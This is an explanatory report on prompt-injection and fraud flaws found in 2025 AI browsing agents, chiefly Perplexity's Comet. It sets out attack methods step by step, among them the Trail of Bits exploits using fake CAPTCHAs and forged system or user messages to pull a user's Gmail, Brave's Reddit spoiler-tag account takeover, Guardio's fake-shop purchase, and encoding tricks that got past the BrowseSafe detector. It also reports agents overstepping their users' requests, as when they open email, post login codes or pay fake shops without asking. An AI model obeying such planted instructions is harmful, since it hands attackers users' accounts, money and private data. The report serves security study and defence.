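# Security flaws outsiders found in AI browsing agents after their 2025 launches

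## How browsing agents work and how their flaws are reported

A browsing agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. It might fill a grocery basket or draft replies to a week of email. In 2025 Perplexity, Opera and OpenAI each released an AI browser, which is a web browser with a built-in browsing agent, and Anthropic released an extension that lets its Claude model act as a browsing agent in Google's Chrome. Outside security researchers began publishing flaws in these products within weeks. They showed that text on a web page could hijack an agent, and that agents would buy from fake shops and follow links to phishing sites, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords or money.

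OpenAI had started earlier in the year with Operator, which worked in a remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent handed control to the user whenever a task needed a login or payment details. The agents released from July onward instead worked in the browser on the user's own machine. This put them inside the user's logged-in session, in which the browser is already signed in to accounts and whoever controls it can act as the user. A site recognises a returning user by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores at login and sends back with each later request. Opera (2025) advertised working inside the existing session as a convenience, since users didn't have to share passwords with a cloud service or log in again.

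| Product | Launch in 2025 | Initial audience | Where the agent's browser ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 23 January | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US | OpenAI's cloud |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July | Subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan, plus some people from a waitlist | User's machine |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 August | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | User's machine |
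| Opera Neon (Opera) | 30 September | A first group of invited subscribers | User's machine |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October | Free, Plus, Pro and Go users on macOS; agent mode for Plus, Pro and Business only | User's machine |

The last column refers to the browser that the agent controlled, not the AI model, which ran on remote servers in every case. The dates are the makers' own. Atlas's date comes from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), and the Chrome extension's comes from Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome release notes*. Comet's comes from Perplexity's announcement of 9 July, as reproduced in Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month* (2025).

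Access to browsing agents widened quickly. Comet became free to everyone on 2 October, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost* (2025). Opera (2025) let anyone subscribe to Neon from 11 December, and a week later Anthropic opened its extension to all paid plans, according to updates in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025 and has since withdrawn Atlas as well. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working, so the published tests of Atlas are hard to rerun on the product itself.

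### From a click to an action

When a user clicks "summarise this page", the browser first has to convert the page into a form a model can process. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious instructions in web pages, lists the usual forms: the page's HTML source code, its accessibility tree (a simplified outline of text and buttons that browsers produce for screen readers), or a screenshot. The choice affects security because HTML can contain text that the page's styling hides from the user.

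Next the software assembles one long input, the prompt. It holds the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the content of the page, usually along with the page's address and a record of earlier steps. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) examined the code of Browser Use, an open-source agent. Browser Use put its standing instructions in the same prompt as details of the open tabs, the current address and the time, with the page's HTML at the very end. The paper calls this a poor place for text that a stranger may have written, because language models give disproportionate weight to the beginning and end of a prompt. The standing instructions also contained no warning about hostile text. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a report from the rival browser maker Brave, Chaikin and Sahib write that Comet had a similar weakness because it passed page text to the model without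 separating it from the user's request.

The prompt then travels to a server. Trail of Bits, the security firm that Perplexity hired to test Comet before launch, mapped what sat on the user's machine and what sat on Perplexity's servers in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). Cookies, browser profiles and browsing data were on the machine, and the chat and agent sessions were on the servers. The assistant's tools connected the two, for instance by fetching the content of an address, controlling the browser and searching its history. Perplexity also kept passwords and card numbers on the device, as TestingCatalog noted in *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. That helps if someone breaks into the company's servers, but much less if someone hijacks the agent, which doesn't need a password for an account that is already open.

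The model produces its output on the server. If the output is a summary, the browser displays it in a side panel and the task ends. The output can also be an action. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browsing agent as a loop in which the software gives the model the current page, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The loop then repeats with whatever page is now on the screen. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), Operator ran the same loop with screenshots until the model judged the task complete or needed the user.

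This loop can carry out actions the user didn't ask for. In Comet, the same assistant that wrote summaries could also open and read pages. If the user typed "summarise this page" and the model responded with an instruction to open the user's email, the browser could open it, and the email would become part of the model's next input.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an attack called indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into content the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The agent then follows those instructions as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer or the AI company's systems.

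In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to correct a comparison that security engineers tend to make between the two attacks. The piece gives an example of prompt injection from recruitment. An employer asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. In SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack, someone types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can stop this completely by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command.

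Language models have no equivalent. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user's words, put markers around the page text, or run a second program that looks for suspicious passages. Each of these makes an injection less likely to work, but none creates the hard boundary that the database has. For that reason, David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem, and OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

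David C advises limiting what a successful injection can do. The piece passes on a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an AI browsing agent that had just read a stranger's comment would lose access to the user's email, because the stranger has none. The agent would be much safer, but it could no longer do a good part of what the companies were selling.

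Prompt injection is a greater risk for a browsing agent than for, say, a model that only sorts CVs. Anthropic gives two reasons. Any page, embedded document or advertisement can contain an injection, and an attacker can use one in many ways because the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that the user did not write and that an attacker could have written. It includes reviews, forum comments and incoming email, so a user who visits only reputable sites still exposes the agent to it.

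### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop scripts, small programs that run as a page loads, from reading pages on other sites. A script on a forum, for example, can't read the bank page open in the next tab. Two pages have the same origin only if the scheme, host name and port in their addresses all match. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a script on a page at http://www.example.com. It can read another page at that address, but not one whose address begins with https, lacks the "www", or uses port 8080 instead of the standard 80.

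The same-origin policy has always let users move data between sites themselves. A user may copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into the forum, and the browser allows this because the user knows what they are doing. A browsing agent can move data in the same way. It reads the bank's page as the user would, the text stays in its record of the conversation, and a few steps later it can type that text into a form on another site. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed an origin. Wang and colleagues compare the injected text on the second page to a script that runs on the agent.

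Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hossen retells the original case, in which a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and also let its callers choose where to save their output. When a caller entered the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the file, although the caller had no permission to change it. In an AI browser, the logged-in session supplies the permission and the web page supplies the target. Other standard protections fail for the same reason. Many sites check that a request came from their own form, and the agent's request passes because the agent opened that form and pressed the button.

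To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues built imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, including banking, email and insurance, and five kinds where an attacker could post, such as Reddit and GitHub. The agent first did a harmless task on a private page, then another on a page containing an injection that asked for the private data. The researchers counted a failure only when the agent wrote out exactly the data the attacker wanted. They ran each of the 50 pairings three times in Atlas, which failed in 99 of the 150 runs. Comet failed in roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of runs, depending on which of three models it used.

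Three runs per pairing are weak evidence about any single combination, and the set-up favoured the attacker because the agent had always just handled the data being targeted. But the researchers wrote these injections by hand and did not refine them against the two products. When they refined injections automatically against open-source agents, the failure rates mostly rose. They also found a leak that needed no attacker. When a page displayed part of another site in a frame and the user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on that page, it copied the framed site's data into the box every time.

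### Testing before release

Companies look for such failures before launch by red-teaming, in which their own staff or hired testers attack the product. OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that Operator's model had recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal session, and said in October that it had done thousands of hours of focused red-teaming on Atlas. Outsiders can learn little from either statement, because the first doesn't give the total number of injections and the second measures effort rather than results.

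The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, is more informative, but it depends heavily on the attacker. Testing with a fixed list of known injections gives a misleadingly low rate once the developers have trained against that list. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after seeing how the agent responds, is a harder test. This attacker can be a person or a program. Anthropic used a program that tried and combined many known techniques, made 100 attempts in each test environment, and calculated the rate over all the attacks.

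A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. Some situations may resist every attempt, while an attacker who learns from failures should succeed more often than the formula predicts. Still, the calculation shows why a company can report a rate near 1% and call the remaining risk meaningful, as Anthropic does.

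Outsiders often cannot tell what testing took place. The Comet entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists "none found" under third-party testing. Trail of Bits had tested Comet with attacks in April 2025, three months before launch, but did not publish its account until February 2026.

### Reporting a flaw

Researchers who find a flaw after launch usually build a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the attack works. For a browsing agent, this might be a test page that makes the agent send data from the researcher's own account to the researcher's own server. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration, and it is the goal of many attacks on these products.

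Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report it privately to the maker and publish after the maker has had time to fix it. Publishing at once would warn users, but it would also show criminals the method while the product is still vulnerable. The threat of publication gives the company a reason to hurry. Brave's researchers, for example, reported their Comet finding to Perplexity on 25 July 2025, gave notice on 11 August that they would publish, and did so on 20 August. The customary period of weeks or months suits a bug that a programmer can correct in a few lines, but it is less clear what should happen at the end of that period when nobody knows how to remove the underlying weakness.

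Many companies invite reports through a bug bounty programme, which pays for flaws that meet its published rules. The AI Agent Index lists a bounty or disclosure programme for Comet. Staff review each incoming report and may mark it "Not Applicable". Programmes use this label differently, but it generally means that the company does not accept the report as a security flaw under its rules and will neither pay for it nor promise a fix. Staff may apply it because they could not reproduce the problem, or because they reproduced it but did not think it qualified as a security flaw.

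Reports about browsing agents are prone to being marked "Not Applicable." Bounty rules were developed for faulty code, but when an agent obeys a web page, all of the browser's code may still run as its programmers intended. The label is therefore weak evidence that a proof of concept failed. It is more useful to know whether anyone else could repeat the attack and whether the company later changed the product.

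## Comet's page summaries: the April 2025 audit and Brave's August report

Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar beside the page the user has open, and summarizing that page is one of the simplest things a user can ask it to do. Trail of Bits, which Perplexity hired to test Comet before launch, attacked this feature in April 2025. Brave attacked it in late July, about two weeks after launch. Both teams showed that when a user asked for a summary, an attacker could obtain text from the user's Gmail. Perplexity's security lead says the company closed the gaps found in the audit before launch, which makes Brave's result harder to explain.

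### The audit before launch

Trail of Bits started with a threat model, a map of where a system keeps private data and how that data travels. It divided Comet into two trust zones, the user's machine and Perplexity's servers. Data passing between them needs to be checked. An attacker who controlled only a web page could not directly access either zone, but anyone who could influence the model's requests could use the assistant's tools to read a page the user was logged in to and send its contents elsewhere.

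The testers then found four ways to influence the model with text on a web page. The simplest was to include instructions for how to summarise the page. The agent often followed them, presumably because they looked like part of the user's request. The testers also invented security checks, such as a CAPTCHA (the puzzle many sites use to keep out automated programs), and found the agent more likely to follow an instruction that seemed to belong to one. They forged system instructions by writing text in the style of a software maker's commands, and they forged user requests in the same way. A marker that introduces a user's message looks much the same in the model's input whether it came from the browser or from a stranger's text on the page.

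The firm built five exploits from these techniques. In each, the user asked Comet to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and Comet sent the user's emails to the attacker's server.

| Exploit | Techniques | What the page told the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security check | Visit an "abuse detection" page, copy its text and submit it for verification |
| Fragments | Summarising instructions | Collect the page's text from three addresses and join the pieces at another |
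| Fragments with a threat | Summarising instructions, fake system instructions | Do the same, under a warning that failure could get the agent shut down |
| Security validator | Fake security check, fake system instructions | Submit the current page and a "notice" page to a checking service before summarising |
| User impersonation | Fake user request, summarising instructions | Go to a second page and follow the summarising steps there |

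Four of the five exploits relied on a redirect, which automatically forwards visitors from one web address to another. The page sent the agent to an address on the attacker's site, which forwarded the browser to Gmail. Because the user was already signed in, the inbox opened, and the agent treated the emails as the text it was supposed to collect. The page didn't have to mention Gmail, so a filter that searched it for the name could have missed the attack.

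The agent could also leak the emails unobtrusively, because data added to the end of a web address reaches the server that receives the request. In the fragments exploit, the agent added the contents of the inbox to the address where it was supposed to join the pieces, then opened that address, without having to write a message or fill in a form. In the validator exploit, the attacker's server even replied that the content was safe, with 98% confidence, so the agent got the result it had been told to expect.

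The user impersonation attack used two web pages. On the first, the attacker wrote a message as if from the user, apologising for picking the wrong page, directing the agent to the second, and giving it permission to share personal information with the attacker's site. When the agent read the request for the emails on the second page, this supposed permission was already in its conversation history. Trail of Bits compares the method to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to a system to gain more.

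The published account doesn't include how many attempts each exploit took or how many ideas failed, so it shows that the attacks were possible in April 2025, but not how reliably they worked.

### An exploit that needed its spelling mistakes

The testers concluded that the threatening version of the fragments exploit worked only because its warning accidentally misspelled "browsing", "succeeding" and "existence". When they corrected the spelling, Comet's agent identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it.

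Trail of Bits calls this surprising and doesn't explain it. Possibly the model had seen many neatly written attacks in training, and the errors made this one look less like them. The audit doesn't test that guess. It also doesn't give a count of runs, so the size of the difference between the two versions is unclear.

A tester who spelled everything correctly on the first try would have seen Comet reject the prompt and recorded a pass, even though the same attack worked with three words misspelled. Retesting a repair has the same problem. A developer who changes the product, reruns the original exploit and sees the agent refuse has learned how it handles that particular text, and perhaps little else.

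Testers can reduce this risk by trying many versions of an attack. Security engineers have long used fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) applies fuzzing to browsing agents, using a language model to generate injections and a live browser to test them. Trail of Bits recommends keeping a library of attack techniques, including multi-step attacks, and running it against the product regularly.

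In *BrowseSafe++*, researchers at Perplexity and two universities later measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. They took injections from real websites and ran them against agents built on seven different models, with 1,024 tasks for each. Unaltered, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. The researchers then had a program revise each failed injection based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in all. Success rose to about 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. A single attempt therefore reveals little about how well an agent resists a persistent attacker, even with the most resistant model. The figures don't isolate the effect of spelling, because the program could also change an injection's wording, formatting and position, and they don't measure Comet's safety, because the agents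 ran in a sandbox instead of the browser.

### Brave's attack through a Reddit comment

Brave found the flaw while developing its own agent and comparing it with existing ones. Every exploit in the audit had required the user to open a page the attacker owned, but Chaikin and Sahib showed that a comment on someone else's site was enough.

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. Most people scroll past without seeing the words, but Comet reads them.
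2. A user opens the thread and clicks the button for a summary. The user does nothing further.
3. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address shown there.
4. The agent goes to Perplexity's login page at an address with an extra dot after "perplexity.ai". The dot leads to the same service, but the browser treats the address as a different site and doesn't apply the existing login. The agent enters the email address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time code for logging in.
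5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
6. The agent replies to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

The attacker reads the reply and uses the two pieces of information to take over the user's Perplexity account.

A one-time code is meant to prove that the person logging in can read the account holder's email. Comet's agent could read that email, so the attacker could pass the check. The attacker also didn't need a server to receive the stolen data, because the agent posted it in a Reddit reply. Blocking connections to unfamiliar sites might have stopped the audit's exploits, which all sent emails to the attacker's own server, but it would not have stopped the Reddit reply.

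Chaikin and Sahib warn that the same method could reach bank accounts, company systems and cloud storage. The warning follows from the access the agent had, but they demonstrated only the takeover of a Perplexity account. Like the audit, their report shows that an attack worked but doesn't measure how often. Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who posts a comment in a busy thread, because every reader who asks for a summary is another attempt.

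### From the first report to publication

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Two days later, Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix. Brave tested again on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. Its final test, on 13 August, suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August.

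Brave then tested Comet again, found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported the problem a second time. It also added a note to its post. The note has no date, but the programmer Simon Willison cited it in a blog post on 25 August, so Comet failed the retest at most twelve days after passing Brave's final test.

Perplexity told the news site CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to Digital Watch's *Brave uncovers vulnerability in Perplexity’s Comet that risked sensitive user data*. This agrees with Brave's test of 13 August but not with the note that Brave added later. Perplexity's statement and the note could both be correct if the patch stopped the attack that Brave had demonstrated but not similar ones.

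Brave followed coordinated disclosure and published its report only when the attack seemed to have stopped working. But the test it relied on could show only that certain versions of the attack no longer worked, so the report came out while Comet was still vulnerable to similar attacks.

### Brave's four mitigations

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes that they thought could have prevented such an attack. The first was for the browser to separate the user's instructions from the page's content when sending both to the model, and to always treat the content as untrusted. They added that once a model has read an untrusted page, the browser should treat the model's output as potentially unsafe too.

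Willison objected that nobody knows how to do the separation reliably. The browser can label the two kinds of text, but nearly three years of attempts had not produced a convincing way to make a model treat them differently. Willison thought it likely that nobody could build a safe browser extension of this kind, and noted that Brave was developing a similar product. He found CaMeL the most credible design. It surrounds the model with a layer of ordinary software that is meant to keep the system secure even when an injection has taken over the model. Sahib replied in an online discussion that Brave knew of the work.

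Brave next proposed independently checking each action against the user's request. The check would have been easy in this case, since summarizing a Reddit thread doesn't require opening Gmail. It becomes much harder when the user has asked the agent to deal with email, because a hijacked agent and an obedient one would both start by opening the inbox.

Brave also wanted the browser to ask the user before any action that affects security or privacy, such as sending an email. A rule that also covered public posts would have interrupted the Reddit attack just before the reply. The same rule might have missed the audit's fragments exploit, in which the agent leaked the emails by opening a web address. Agents open addresses constantly, and a user who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests.

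Chaikin and Sahib's last proposal was to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody could enter the more powerful mode by accident and the agent had only the permissions its task required. They asked whether a browser needs to be able to open an email account to summarise a Reddit discussion. Trail of Bits later also advised developers to limit an agent to the minimum permissions for its core function.

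Both sets of attacks support this proposal more strongly than the others. If the summary button had called a model that could only read the current page and produce text, neither the Reddit comment nor any of the five audit exploits could have reached Gmail, whatever their wording. An injection could still have made the summary false. The restriction also doesn't protect someone who asks an agent to work across email and the open web, which is much of what Perplexity was offering. But unlike separating instructions from content, it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

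### Why the audit did not prevent the August finding

In both the audit and Brave's report, the user asked for a summary, and the agent treated text on the page as an instruction, opened Gmail in the logged-in session and passed on what it read. Yet Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

Perplexity may have fixed the particular exploits without fixing the weakness that allowed them. For example, preventing the agent from copying text after a redirect to Gmail would have stopped four of the audit's exploits but not Brave's, in which the agent went to Gmail directly. In July and August, one fix failed overnight and another passed a test but failed soon afterwards, which fits a pattern of narrow repairs. If the repairs made before launch were also narrow, Polley's statement and Brave's report can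 both be correct.

Alternatively, Perplexity may have had a broader fix in place and undone it by changing the product. Between April and July it could have switched models, rewritten the standing instructions or given the assistant new tools, and any of these changes can weaken a defence without anyone noticing. However, neither Perplexity nor Trail of Bits has described such a change. Running the April exploits against the July version could have tested this, but neither Brave nor Trail of Bits reports doing so. Trail of Bits doesn't mention a retest before launch either, so Perplexity is the only source for the claim that the original exploits had stopped working.

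Fixing individual cases may also never remove the flaw. As long as the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, each repair closes one route and leaves an unknown number of others open. The misspelled warning is a small example from Comet itself, and *BrowseSafe++* gives figures for revised injections. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes even a very low failure rate as unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. In October, Brave reported other routes into Comet and rival products and concluded that indirect prompt injection was "a systemic challenge", as Willison recorded.

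The evidence suggests that Perplexity made narrow repairs, which cannot remove the underlying flaw. A later product change could also have contributed, but nothing published points to one, and the events make sense without it. Trail of Bits refers readers to a company blog post and a research paper on prompt injection for details of how Perplexity dealt with the findings. The paper appeared in November 2025, four months after launch, and drew on data from an agent that already had millions of users. The defence it describes was therefore not ready in its published form at launch, whatever else Perplexity had done by then. Polley may be right about the five exploits, but fixing them gave users little evidence of how Comet would respond to a new one.

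### BrowseSafe, the later detector

Polley co-wrote the paper, *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). It describes a separate AI model of the same name that checks content for injections before the agent uses it. In the paper's design, developers mark every tool that can return untrusted content, such as one that reads web pages or emails. When the agent calls a marked tool, the system takes the raw content and discards any existing AI summary of it, since an injection may have influenced the summary. It cuts long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel. If the detector flags even one chunk, the system withholds the entire page and gives the agent a notice instead. The notice leaves out the malicious text, partly so that the agent doesn't follow it while explaining the danger to the user.

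To train and test the detector, the researchers built 14,719 web pages, about half of which contained an attack. They began with 100,000 anonymised tool outputs from a working browser agent, placed text from real sites in realistic HTML and inserted eleven types of injection. They put some injections in parts of the page that aren't displayed, such as code comments, and used a language model to work others into visible paragraphs. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, because without them detectors memorised the vocabulary of injections. They used 11,039 pages for training and 3,680 for testing.

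| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 0.978 | 0.841 | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, largest reasoning budget | 0.935 | 0.801 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.930 | 0.792 | 0.855 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, medium reasoning | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.796 |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 0.983 | 0.221 | 0.360 |

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported the company's figure of 91% as a detection rate, but it is close to the F1 score. The article's figures of 35% for PromptGuard-2 and 85% for GPT-5 also match F1 scores in the paper. PromptGuard-2, a small detector from Meta,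 caught only about a fifth of the attacks.

BrowseSafe did better than the larger general models and took less than a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took more than 20 seconds with reasoning on. But it had an advantage because it was trained on pages made in the same way as the test pages. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the other models would equal or beat it after the same training.

The high precision also depends on the test's even mix of attacked and harmless pages. The scores imply that BrowseSafe wrongly flagged nearly 2% of the harmless pages. If one page in a thousand contained an attack, a detector with these error rates would raise about 24 alarms for each attack it caught. Perplexity can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks. The paper suggests sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model.

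The detector also did worse on some unfamiliar material. The researchers trained further versions of it, each time leaving out part of the data and then testing on that part. The F1 score stayed high, at 0.935, on websites the detector had not seen, but dropped to 0.863 on new types of attack and 0.788 on injections in new positions on the page. Across all the models in the study, visible text was harder to check than hidden code. That matters for attacks like Brave's, because someone who can only post a comment has to put the instructions in its text rather than in the page's hidden form fields. BrowseSafe checks only text, so it offers no protection against instructions inside an image.

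Within a month, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa (2025) ran an outside test of the released model on their own server, described in *Red Teaming BrowseSafe*. They work for Lasso, which sells AI security products. Their software disguised malicious requests and placed them inside HTML. BrowseSafe marked 36% of the attempts as safe. It did worst when the researchers had encoded the text, such as in Pig Latin, the NATO spelling alphabet or base32, a scheme that represents data as letters and digits.

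The researchers labelled each miss "hacked", which overstates the result. They tested the detector without an agent, and an encoded instruction does harm only if an agent decodes and follows it. Dror and colleagues also write that, by Perplexity's benchmarks, none of the tests should have succeeded, but the paper reports that the detector misses about 16% of attacks. The 36% is compatible with that figure because Lasso used a different mix of attacks, and the paper also found that the detector is weaker on attacks unlike those in its training data.

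Neither test shows how often an attacker could get past BrowseSafe and take control of Comet. The nearest evidence comes from *BrowseSafe++*, which pairs a newer Perplexity detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, with an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers did not test the original BrowseSafe. The new detector blocked 94.5% of pages containing injections as found on the web. When the researchers let their program revise each injection up to 64 times, it succeeded on 84.2% of tasks with the detector and 93.6% without it. The detector did slow the program, whose success rate after eight attempts was 60.4% with the detector and 78.9% without it. On clean pages, the agent completed 91.2% of its tasks with the detector running and 97.9% without it.

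## Fake shops and phishing pages: the Guardio and LayerX tests

A fraudulent shop doesn't need the planted instructions that a detector like BrowseSafe looks for. It shows a product and a payment form, and an agent whose user wants the product may fill in the form. In August 2025, the same month Brave published its Reddit attack, the security company Guardio tested Comet on two ordinary frauds of this kind and on one prompt injection. *Scamlexity*, by Guardio's Nati Tal and Shaked Chen, describes the tests.

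### Guardio's three tests of Comet

For the first test, the researchers made a fake Walmart shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder. The site had realistic product listings and a working checkout. With the shop open in Comet, they told the agent, "Buy me an Apple Watch." The agent searched the page's HTML for the right buttons, put a watch in the basket and went to the checkout. It filled in the address and card details saved in the browser and placed the order without asking for confirmation.

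Guardio says many clues showed that the site wasn't Walmart's. Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers* names two of them, an odd logo and an odd web address. The address matters more, because a forger can copy a logo perfectly but can't put a shop on Walmart's domain. Browsing agents usually receive the address with the page, so Comet's agent probably had enough information to notice the fraud.

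In the second test, the researchers emailed the user from a new ProtonMail account, posing as a Wells Fargo investment manager, and linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. The user left Comet to handle the inbox. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and opened the link without asking the user or checking the sender's address or the page's address. It then prompted the user to enter their credentials on the fake login page and helped fill in the form.

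Press reports made this sound worse. Engadget wrote that Comet put a bank username and password into the page, and iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* says Comet filled in the credentials automatically. In Guardio's account, the user still took part and could have stopped. But the user had never looked at the sender's address or the link, and reached the login page because the agent had presented it as the bank's. Handing control to the user at login, as Operator did, doesn't help much if the agent has already chosen the wrong page and the user trusts that choice.

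Only the third test used a hidden instruction. Guardio adapted it from ClickFix, a fraud in which a fake CAPTCHA tricks people into running harmful code on their computers. In the test, the user received a message that seemed to come from a doctor's office, with a link to blood test results, and asked Comet to handle it. The link led to a page with a CAPTCHA checkbox, which Comet should have asked the user to solve. The page also contained text, hidden from people by its styling, that described the puzzle as one an AI could solve for the user. Comet clicked a button on the page, and the browser downloaded a file.

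Guardio had made the file harmless. A criminal could have supplied malware, although a downloaded program usually does no damage until someone opens it. Tal and Chen write that the same method could make an agent send emails or share files from cloud storage, but their demonstration stopped at the download. Perplexity had seen a similar exploit before launch, in the Trail of Bits audit, that also relied on a fake CAPTCHA.

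### Fraud without hidden instructions

In the watch test, Comet did what the user asked. No attacker had written instructions for the agent, and every step it took was a normal part of buying a watch, so most defences against prompt injection would not help. A detector would find no injected text in the shop. Separating the user's words from the page's content would make no difference, because the agent was following the user's words. Brave had proposed checking each action against the user's request, and a purchase would pass that check.

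The Wells Fargo email is less clear-cut, since any phishing email contains a request to its reader. But this request was in plain view and written for a person, and a real bank could have sent much the same message. A filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

Other researchers have since built tests around this kind of failure. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, writes that in most of the password manager company's scenarios the model is "faithfully following the user's request", and the request leads somewhere dangerous. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes tasks in which the user tells the agent to open an email, follow a cancellation link and fill in the form with details from a text file, but the form belongs to a phisher. A company that tested its agent only for prompt injection could record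 an attack success rate of zero and still release a product that pays fake shops.

Asking the user to confirm the payment would have interrupted the purchase, but a user who had just asked for an Apple Watch would probably agree to a prompt that said only "Buy this Apple Watch?" The browser would need to show who would receive the money and, preferably, that the site's address isn't Walmart's. An agent that can tell the address is wrong could also refuse to pay without asking the user.

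### What Guardio's results can support

Guardio ran the shop test several times. In some runs Comet treated the site as suspicious and refused, in some it stopped at the checkout and prompted the user to finish, and in others it completed the purchase. Guardio doesn't say how many runs there were or how many ended in each way, so Comet could have paid in most of them or in only a few. Even a low rate would put shoppers at risk. Without the counts, the test is almost useless as a baseline for judging whether Comet got better or worse after August.

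iTnews tried some online purchases with Comet and found that it would fill a basket but would not enter personal or payment details or check out. According to the article, Comet is supposed to refuse to do these things. That agrees with some of Guardio's runs. It also suggests that Perplexity had a safeguard that worked unreliably, which is a different fault from having none. iTnews asked Perplexity for comment and had no reply to print. It did quote Comet's own assistant, which said that the problems were real and underappreciated, but a chatbot's opinion of its maker's product isn't evidence of anything.

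The researchers also opened the fake shop themselves, rather than leaving the agent to find a seller. A user who opens a site and says "buy me a watch" has arguably already chosen the seller, and an agent might reasonably give some weight to that. Guardio argues that people do reach fake shops this way, through advertisements, spam and manipulated search results. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents behave on fraudulent websites, supports this. It reports that the top sponsored result of a Google search led to an imitation of the supermarket chain ALDI. Still, Guardio's test doesn't show whether Comet would have picked the fake Walmart if the user had asked for a watch from an empty tab. Agents do seem to make that mistake too. In November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that AI bots were steering shoppers towards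 shops that scammers had built with AI.

Tal and Chen say that agents lack people's instinctive scepticism, and Engadget says that people are much more likely to catch these scams. Guardio didn't show the shop or the email to human volunteers, so neither claim is based on a direct comparison. Many people might have failed too. Meller cites a 1Password survey in which 61% of Americans said they had fallen victim to phishing.

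The tests show that Comet could buy from a fake shop without confirmation and could lead a user to a phishing page, but not how often it did either or whether it did worse than its users would have. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity on 31 October, Amazon (2025) nevertheless cited press coverage of the Guardio and Brave reports as grounds for concern about Comet.

### LayerX's test of phishing pages

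Browsers have a defence against phishing that involves no AI model. Before loading a page, the browser checks the page's address against a list of known malicious ones and, if it finds a match, shows a warning instead. Google maintains the best-known list, Safe Browsing, and lets other browser makers use it.

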